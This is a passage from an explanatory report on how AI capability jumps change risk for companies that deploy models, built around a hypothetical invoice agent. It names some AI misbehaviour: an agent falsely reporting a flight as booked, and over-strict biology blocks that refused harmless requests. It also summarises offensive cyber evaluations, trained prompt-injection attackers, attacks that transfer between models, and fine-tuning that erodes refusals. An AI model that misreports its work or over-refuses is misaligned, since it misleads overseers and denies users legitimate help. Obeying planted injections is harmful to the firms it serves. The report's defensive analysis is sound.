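Mythos Preview also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. A deployer that watches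 only for new model names would have missed that gain.

### What later models can do

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy. Its designers gave the network strong access controls and automated protection on each computer, and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The step from Sol to Astra was a capability jump for this task. The typical cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

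| Simulated network | Model | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

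Zero Energy still differed from a real company in important ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to respond. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a badly configured router let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. Even so, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget or a human helper could improve them, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

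*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, was more cautious. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% at evading detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Attackers' models may therefore have become much better at breaking in but not much better at hiding, which would make monitoring more valuable.

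Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He said the test did not prove, however, that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That advice applies to the finance department even if its code has not changed since then.

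Attackers can use these abilities only if they can get a suitable model. Providers of hosted models can refuse requests and ban users, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

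Open-weight models have advanced since then. TechInformed's article *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* covers a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and Moonshot has since published the weights. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A firm that assesses its invoice agent now and will not review it for another year should therefore assume that criminals will have a model like Astra by then.

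### Was the alarm justified?

Some security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Alex Stamos of the start-up Corridor called its presentation of the model a "marketing schtick", and the investor Ramez Naam considered the model a fairly normal release, in line with earlier progress. The security firm Aisle tested small, cheap open-weight models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and found that they reproduced much of the analysis. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, concluded that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

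Aisle's test is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it used flaws Anthropic had already found. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding one in millions of lines of code. An attacker also has to turn the flaw into a working attack, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview was a major advance at this task. The model was around seven months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks.

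Whichever side of the dispute is right, the finance department's old estimate of fraud and intrusion needs checking. If Mythos Preview was exceptional, the department faced a dangerous new kind of attacker from April, or would face one once other models caught up. If small models could already do much of the same work, attackers had the ability earlier, and the department's last assessment may have been too optimistic.

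The doubters also need to account for later results. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. These estimates rest on few long tasks, and AISI had timed human experts on only some of them. But Astra's success on Zero Energy does not depend on the estimates, and it makes what happened in April look less like an isolated event.

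### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full network attack uses about 100 million tokens. That would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest models. These are prices per attempt, and a low price doesn't help an attacker if the model can never complete the attack. If three attempts in ten succeed, as in AISI's April test, each success with Mythos Preview would cost about $17,000–$33,000 on average.

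But the bulletin's prices may be too high. AISI put the cost of a run of the same length at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and at $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Much of the difference probably comes from discounts that providers give when a model rereads text it has already processed. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so most of these cheaper attacks would fail on a similar network, though they might succeed against a small firm with an unpatched server.

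When attacks become cheaper, more companies are worth attacking. Suppose a criminal expects to steal €20,000 from a company with a 5% chance of success. The expected gain is €1,000, which doesn't justify a week of a skilled person's work but does justify €150 of computing. A medium-sized manufacturer may have been safe partly because it was not worth an expert's time, and it could lose that protection without doing anything differently.

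It is harder to show that AI has made successful attacks on companies more common. Aldasoro and colleagues note that reported data breaches jumped in 2025 and that more of them were automated. But the records are incomplete, and attackers don't report which tools they used. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, which are very different targets from an accounts office.

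### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Britain, two government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace of fixes will last or fall once developers have dealt with the existing bugs. If it falls because few serious bugs remain, everyone who uses the software will be safer.

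A defender does not always need the newest model. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of trials in the British government, reports that many frontier and near-frontier models were about equally good at scanning code when experts broke the work into small tasks. Every model AISI tried on one of its own systems found something worth fixing. The finance department could therefore keep its invoice agent on the old model and use a different model to check the code around the agent.

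These repairs help a company only if it installs them. Newly published critical vulnerabilities, which are flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10, averaged about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that these counts also reflect the growth of the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. The 2026 figure covers less than seven weeks, and many of the flaws may be in software that a given company does not use.

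Even with those reservations, the rise makes it more dangerous not to update software. Attackers learn what to look for when a flaw is published, and better models shorten the time they need to exploit it. If the manufacturer freezes the invoice agent's code and never updates the libraries it relies on, the agent will lack fixes for flaws that attackers can read about. The manufacturer can pin the model to avoid negative flips and still install security updates for the software around it.

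Attackers keep some advantages even when both sides have the same tools. An intruder needs only one way in, so a company has to protect every system all the time. The company also has to avoid disrupting its own business, which attackers don't have to worry about. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls it an "inconvenient truth" that defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers. An agent that shuts down a suspicious server could stop the payroll, so a company first has to work out which actions are safe to automate.

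Restricted access gave some defenders a head start for a while. A week after the announcement, Jake Scheetz of the security company NetSPI said that more than 99% of Mythos Preview's findings were still unpatched by design, so that the companies with access could fix them before anyone published the details. The manufacturer was not one of those companies, but it would benefit if one of them supplied its operating system or browser and it installed the updates.

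### How financial supervisors responded

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, treated the advance as changing every bank's risk. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter to bank chief executives dated 7 July 2026, gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, argued that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. She described this as a long-term shift that did not depend on any single tool.

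The ECB expected the plans to cover faster patching, better monitoring and checks on technology suppliers in the short term, with priority for internet-facing systems. In the longer term, it expected banks to replace outdated technology and prepare to recover from attacks. It told them to assume that intruders would get past their outer defences. It also postponed a separate questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free staff for the work.

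Buch asked banks to review how much risk they were willing to accept, both from using frontier models and from indirect exposure to them. A company that never upgrades can still become less safe through indirect exposure. The banks were in roughly that position, since CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that euro area banks had no access to Mythos at the time.

On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning it had adopted in June. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the ESRB said the models could find flaws and carry out full attacks on their own, which it called a "paradigm shift" in cybersecurity and a source of systemic risk. Its scenarios ranged from a slow loss of confidence in smaller banks to coordinated attacks on payment systems. It urged operators to review their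 defences and supervisors to make sure they did.

Other central banks agreed about the danger but were less willing to set deadlines. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning sensible but preferred sharing information about weaknesses with banks to "issuing edicts". Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve favoured lighter supervision for lower-risk uses of AI and put more weight on innovation. A deadline makes it harder for banks to delay the work, but it may lead them to focus more on writing a good plan than on patching their servers.

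The banks had many weaknesses to address in their action plans. On 20 November, Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported that the ECB's latest supervisory review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. These figures describe the banks' systems, not the quality of their plans. The ECB intends to compare the plans before sharing its conclusions with the banks. Buch had warned in July that unresolved weaknesses could become more serious as the threat grew. A bank may have been right to record a flaw as tolerable in 2025, but the same flaw may no longer be tolerable, even if it has not changed.

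### Automated attacks on the agent itself

A fraudster can also attack the invoice agent directly by having a model write the hidden instructions. The chance of success may then depend on the capability gap between the attacking model and the agent's model, because a stronger attacker can write more persuasive text and a stronger target is better able to recognize the deception. If so, the risk to a company that pins its model rises as attackers move to newer ones.

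The experiment by Nöther and colleagues cannot test whether risk can rise for a company that does not upgrade, because the hostile agent and its targets ran on the same model. Other evidence shows that an attacker can succeed with a model far weaker than the target model, if the weaker model has been trained to attack.

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, to write prompt injections. They tested it on simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The table compares its success rate with that of the best of six standard handwritten attacks.

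| Target model | Best handwritten attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only, with an extra filter) | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |

The handwritten attacks never succeeded against Meta's injection-resistant version of Llama, but the trained attacker succeeded 21.9% of the time. A company that had tested this model with only the handwritten attacks would have recorded an attack success rate of zero, and that figure could become badly wrong without any change to the model.

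The attacks also did not disrupt users' tasks. GPT-5 nano completed 90% of them while under attack, compared with 80% without an attack, because the researchers had rewarded their attacker for letting the user's task succeed.

The trained attacker did better in the table partly because it could make up to 260 tries at each case and learn from the results, whereas the handwritten attacks had fixed wording. Still, the trained attacker also did better than other automated methods with a similar number of tries. A fraudster who sent 260 strange invoices to one company would probably attract attention. But some of the attacks also worked on models and tasks they had not been developed for, so the fraudster could develop an attack elsewhere and send the company only the final version.

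All four models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates do not apply to current models. The rates are more relevant to a company that has stayed on an old model. Attackers who learn a new technique can still use their earlier ones, so the best available attack on an unchanged agent can get better over time but not worse. The rate can fall only if someone changes the defences, such as by updating the provider's filter or adding a check within the department.

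### The loss from an unchanged agent

Suppose, with invented figures, that the manufacturer received 200 malicious invoices in the year of its last assessment. The agent accepted 2% of them as genuine, the department's checks stopped half of the resulting payments, and each payment that got through cost the manufacturer €5,000. A year later, the manufacturer's model, code and checks are the same, but forgeries are cheaper to make and more convincing.

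| | Last assessment | A year later | A year later, with a better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious invoices | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Share that fool the agent | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of bad payments not caught | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Loss per payment | €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | €10,000 | €75,000 | €7,500 |

If ordinary mistakes cost €40,000 in both years, the total rises from €50,000 to €115,000. The department could not detect this increase by retesting the agent on last year's genuine invoices, because the agent would score the same as before.

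The last column assumes the department adds the software check on account numbers and that the check stops 95% of the bad payments. The fraud loss then falls below its original level without a new model. An upgrade might also help if the new model were harder to hijack, but the same number of forgeries would still arrive, and a flaw in the accounting software would still need a patch.

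## Can ordinary deployments carry catastrophic or shared risk?

The forged invoices in that example cost only the manufacturer money, but a deployment can also harm people outside the firm. It might let somebody use a dangerous ability of the underlying model, such as helping to make a weapon, or a fault in the model might affect many firms at once. A capability jump could increase both risks, because people can do more harm by misusing a better model and more firms will want to use it.

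### When a provider treats a model as dangerous

Many large providers have a safety framework, a published policy for handling models that could cause severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra protection. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, and nine set conditions for holding a release back.

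A threshold describes what a model would help someone do. In the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human involvement by using connected laboratory equipment. OpenAI does not release a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic draws a similar line between known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2).

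The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, explains how providers test for these abilities. They can begin by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they consider safe. If the new model is stronger, they may test whether it removes an obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The most demanding tests simulate much of an attack and measure how far people get with and without the model.

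Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how the results affect a release. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

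Cyber safeguards also depend on the model's cyber ability. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5, which is much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public. For Opus 5.5, it kept Opus 5's cyber policy but temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Help Net Security reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 are rerouted to the older Opus 4.8.

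One model can also come with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A deployer therefore needs to know which configuration it is buying, as well as how capable the model is.

The safeguards can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they stopped too many harmless requests. The company kept blocking dual-use work, which can serve both medicine and weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

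*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes regular tests of models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Most scores stayed level between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but one Anthropic model's answer rate on harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%, a change that a system card published at launch would not have shown.

For the manufacturer, stricter biological safeguards would mostly mean more blocked bills for laboratory chemicals.

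### How much do models help novices?

The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could do without that protection.

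Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference. On a DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The models tested were also at least a year older than Opus 5.5.

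Novices gained much more on computer-based biology problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all the help available. The two studies are compatible if people gain knowledge from models more easily than manual skill, but neither can show how much the models released since would help in a laboratory.

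### Which deployments could expose a dangerous ability?

A deployment adds to the danger only if it gives someone help they could not easily get elsewhere. The invoice agent adds almost nothing because it has a fixed prompt and returns a few fields to the payment system. A supplier could hide a question about pathogens in an invoice, but any answer would end up in the manufacturer's records. The supplier could more easily ask the provider's own chat product.

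An open-ended chat assistant lets strangers ask anything, but if it runs on a hosted model with the usual safeguards, a malicious customer gains little over using the provider's own product. The customer might gain more if the deployer has special access, for example through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and biology. If an approved company used that access for a public chatbot, anonymous visitors might get help that Anthropic meant only for specialists. The provider might also see only the company's account, which would make it harder to identify and ban a dangerous visitor.

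| Deployment | What an outsider can do | Remaining protection | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed invoice workflow | Hide text in an invoice, but receive no free-form answer | Provider's safeguards and fixed output fields | Very small |
| Open-ended chat on a hosted model | Ask anything | Provider's safeguards, unless the deployer has reduced restrictions | Usually small |
| Fine-tuning access | Train the model further and then ask anything | Provider's filters and checks on training data, if any | Larger |
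| Chat on self-hosted open weights | Ask anything | The model's own refusals and whatever the deployer adds | Depends on the model and on who else offers it |

People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model without a deployer's help. But the largest models need expensive computers to run, so a free, unfiltered chatbot built on one could still give someone access they could not otherwise afford. A company that uses the same model to process its own invoices, with no public access, adds very little risk.

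A deployment's tools can also expose the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without its product safeguards and found that it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but also refused malicious requests least often. This is a concern for a company that offers strangers a coding agent with internet access. An attacker could do much less with an invoice agent that cannot run code or reach outside systems.

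### Does fine-tuning weaken refusals?

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests during training, and further training can undo some of that. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues (2023) with the finding that even harmless training examples can have this effect. Later research found that harmless examples do more damage when the model's internal representations of them resemble those of harmful material.

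The problem persists in newer open models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on school maths problems made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced safety more. *DataShield* (2026) finds that general-purpose training data did similar damage to Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It proposes removing, before training, the examples that push a model furthest towards compliance.

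Some measurements may exaggerate or miss the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples in which a fine-tuned model produced incoherent text, so an automatic safety score meant little. A model that answers a dangerous question with nonsense has stopped refusing but is not much use to an attacker.

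These experiments used small open models, which may lack the knowledge to give dangerous help. They are weak evidence about fine-tuned versions of the most capable hosted models, whose providers may also run separate filters that the customer's training does not affect. But they show that a company cannot assume a model still refuses what it refused before fine-tuning, even if the training data was only old invoices. Weaker refusals would matter little inside the invoice workflow, but more if the company later reused the fine-tuned model for a public helpline.

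### What the safety frameworks leave out

A model below every threshold can still be a bad choice for paying invoices. The frameworks mostly cover severe harm to the public, so a provider does not test whether a particular customer has given its agent too much access or keeps its backups in the wrong place. Cohere's framework also covers illegal discrimination and insecure code, and NVIDIA's also covers unlawful discrimination at scale, but those categories don't cover an individual company's permissions, data or checks.

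The Frontier Model Forum's report is narrower still, covering tests of what a model can do but not whether new safeguards work or how providers monitor for harm after release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when Anthropic uses them internally. That argument is about models acting against their developers' intentions, not people misusing them, and a deleted customer database would be far too small to count as a catastrophe.

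The same risk report also records changes to Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. Two models on the same side of a threshold in different years may therefore have been judged by different standards.

### Why firms that share a model can fail together

The invoice agent is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the manufacturer has much less control over a fault in the model itself. If a provider changes a widely used model and the new version misreads a common date format, every firm that relies on it to read dates could start paying late in the same week.

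Suppose 20 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. Their failures are independent if they use unrelated systems, but if they all depend on one model and fail only when it does, they all fail together.

| | Independent firms | Fully linked firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures per month | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 82% | 99% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 18% | 1% |
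| Chance that all 20 fail | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

Each firm's own risk is the same in both columns, so a firm that looks only at its own expected loss will see no difference. The difference matters to a supplier that sells to all 20 firms. If each firm owes it €50,000, independent failures would rarely delay more than one or two payments in a month. Linked failures would usually delay none, but about once every eight years they would delay all 20, leaving the supplier short €1 million at once.

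Real firms are somewhere in between because their data and checks differ. But even a small shared cause matters. If only 0.2 percentage points of each firm's 1% came from the shared model and the rest from its own mistakes, all 20 would fail together about once in 42 years. That would practically never happen with fully independent failures.

A capability jump can therefore lower the average loss and still make it more likely that many firms fail at once. If the 20 independent firms all move to one better model that halves each firm's chance of failure, the expected number of failures falls from 0.2 to 0.1 a month. If that model is the only cause of failure, the chance that all 20 fail together in a given month rises from almost nothing to 0.5%.

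### Do different models make different mistakes?

Firms could avoid some of this shared risk by using different models, but only if those models fail on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the set covering 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In the set covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

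Models shared more of their errors when they came from the same company or had a similar design or size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities.

This weakens the common practice of having one model check another. Suppose the invoice agent misreads 1,000 amounts and a second model, reading the same invoices, also gets 300 of them wrong. If both models give the same wrong amount for a third of those 300, 100 errors pass the check. If they do so for 60%, 180 errors pass. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and underrated more accurate ones.

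They also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none, though some of those people may have been unsuitable. If every employer had used the same model, they would all have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would have received no interview.

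Using a variety of models was not always better. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms got the best candidates by using the latest models, even though those models shared more errors than a random mix. Applicants who got jobs were also more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model. A company that chooses a weaker model only to be different may therefore lose more through ordinary errors than it gains in protection against shared ones.

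All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a multiple-choice question allows fewer possible errors than an invoice. Some questions also have one especially plausible wrong answer, which would lead even unrelated models to make the same mistake. The exact rates do not apply to the manufacturer, but they are a good reason to measure whether its two models fail on the same invoices.

### How many models share an ancestor?

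Two models with different names may be fine-tuned versions of the same original. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,859 applications collected from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and traces which models were the starting point for others. Of the 109,211 models in the sample, 90.1% descended from 161.

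That figure overstates how concentrated actual use is. The researchers started with models that applications used, then added all their descendants, so a popular ancestor added thousands of models to the sample whether or not anyone used them. The most widely used model appeared in only 64 applications. The sample also omits most of the hosted services that businesses buy, so it cannot show what share of companies depend on OpenAI or Anthropic.

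The study is more useful as a warning about hidden dependence. Models built from a flawed original may inherit the flaw, although fine-tuning can remove or change it. A provider can repair a hosted model for every customer at once, but each firm that downloaded a flawed model has to replace its own copy. Software libraries create the same problem. Ma and colleagues found that 49% of the applications used libraries with known security flaws, and that about 70% of those applications could have reduced the risk by installing available fixes.

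### Attacks that work on several models

Using different models also gives limited protection against an attacker who can reuse the same hidden instructions. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 630 combinations of task and attack, with instructions planted in copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted link or button. The success rate ranged from 13% against GPT-5 to 43% against DeepSeek-R1.

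Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with about 27% for all attacks against those five models. Attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop an attack against the most resistant model and expect it to work on weaker ones.

This creates a risk for firms that stay on an old model. A fraudster who finds wording that works against the newest model may be able to use it against many companies still on older ones. Moving to a more resistant model helps against attacks developed on weaker ones, as the replayed attacks in the Gray Swan competition showed.

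Korgul and colleagues tested models from 2025. Clicking a link is only the first step in a theft, and an invoice agent that cannot open links would not have failed their test. The same wording could still affect many companies if their agents have similar tools.

### Shared updates and fallbacks

Shared failures can start with a routine update. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) considers an insurer that uses one model both to set prices and to estimate the cost of open claims. An update could change both at once. If many insurers use the same model, a correction that raises its estimate of flood risk in a region could lead several of them to reduce cover there at the same time, even if the correction is right.

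An outage would similarly affect many firms at once. If a model became unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did for every customer in June 2026, insurers that rely on it to read claim documents could all delay payments. When a model is retired, customers who have put off upgrading must all test and install a replacement by the same deadline.

Blier-Wong argues that buying from a second vendor does not help if both vendors use the same underlying model, because the fallback may have the defect it is meant to protect against. The paper recommends a fallback that does not depend on the model, such as a conventional calculation based on an insurer's structured records. It also notes that sharing a model spreads the cost of developing it and lets every user benefit from a repair.

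The paper offers reasoning and proposes experiments, but it does not measure how often insurers fail together. Differences in customers, contracts and further model training could make the same error expensive for one insurer and harmless for another. Blier-Wong proposes measuring how much of the risk comes from sharing a model by comparing insurers that share one with insurers that have the same policies and data but separately trained models.

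The manufacturer can apply the advice about fallbacks without waiting for those experiments. Before paying for a second invoice service, it can ask which model the service uses and who hosts it. For urgent bills, its own clerks would be a more independent fallback, if it still employs enough people who know how to match an invoice to an order.

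## How should a deployer test a new model version before adopting it?

Clerks can take over if a new version fails, but finding the failures before the agent pays anyone is cheaper. A sensible order is to write down what the application must do, build tests grouped by the harm a failure would cause, run the old and new versions on the same cases, and test the new version's resistance to attacks and its permissions. A version that passes can then run on live work without its output being used. After that, the deployer can release it for a small share of cases while still being able to switch back to the old version.

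### Required behaviour and compatibility gates

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way for deployers to control upgrades even when the provider tells them little. The deployer first writes a production contract, a list of rules for the application with a measurable limit for each. It then builds a set of tests for each kind of risk and runs every test several times. A compatibility gate compares the results for each set with the contract and blocks the new version if any set misses its limit. The deployer can then change the prompt or workflow, or use a fallback, and rerun the tests.

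The paper's example is an assistant that writes software. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, including some mandatory ones. All of its structured output must follow the required format, and none of its code may violate the security rules. The gate checks each group separately, so good database code cannot make up for a security hole.

The researchers admit that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. A deployer can do better by starting from what each kind of failure costs. The finance department's contract might look like this, with invented limits:

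| Kind of failure | Example of a test | Limit for adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account | An invoice whose account number differs from the supplier record | None in 3,000 invoices |
| Wrong amount or double payment | The same bill sent twice, or a decimal comma instead of a point | At most 5 more per 1,000 than the old model |
| Needless referral to a clerk | A supplier's address with "St" instead of "Street" | At most 50 more per 1,000 than the old model |
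| Unreadable output | Each type of document the agent handles | None |
| Obeying a planted instruction | A hidden note asking for payment to a new account | No payment made and no record changed |
| Acting beyond its permissions | An invoice with no purchase order | No order created and no record edited |

Writing the contract can expose rules the department never settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tests on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If one clerk would pay an invoice two cents above the order and another would hold it, the department has to choose a rule before it can judge whether any model is right.

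### Building the tests

Past failures are a good source of tests because the deployer already knows that they happen and what harm they cause. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends a mix of typical, unusual and hostile cases, and warns against test sets that do not resemble real traffic. For an agent, it also recommends checking that the model chose the right tool and gave it the right information. For example, an invoice agent might correctly choose the payment tool but enter the invoice number as the amount.

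The tests should include cases where the agent ought to act and cases where it ought not to. If every test invoice with a changed account number were fraudulent, a model that blocked all such invoices would get a perfect score but, once deployed, would leave suppliers that really had changed banks unpaid.

The correct answers can come from old records or from staff. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* suggests having an early version of the system draft answers for experts to correct. This saves time, but a clerk who starts from a plausible draft may overlook its mistakes, so the department should have someone answer a sample without seeing the drafts.

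Ordinary software can check exact output, such as amounts and account numbers. For less exact output, such as a letter to a supplier, many firms use another model as the judge. OpenAI's guide reports that strong judge models agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, but that they tend to prefer longer answers. Agreement also depends on the judge's instructions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its agents. With a short, handwritten prompt, two of the bank's judge models agreed no more often than chance, because one gave every case the same verdict. After the bank improved the prompt using analysts' explanations, the models' agreement was 0.745 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

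The test should examine what the agent did as well as what it said it did. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked when the database contains no reservation. The department can run each test of the invoice agent on a copy of the payment system and check which payments the agent scheduled.

### A trial with seven Claude models

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models, from Opus 3 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts on authentication, data checking and structured output, and ran each three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python on one task, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Either change could break an application that reads the output automatically, even if the model's average score hardly moved.

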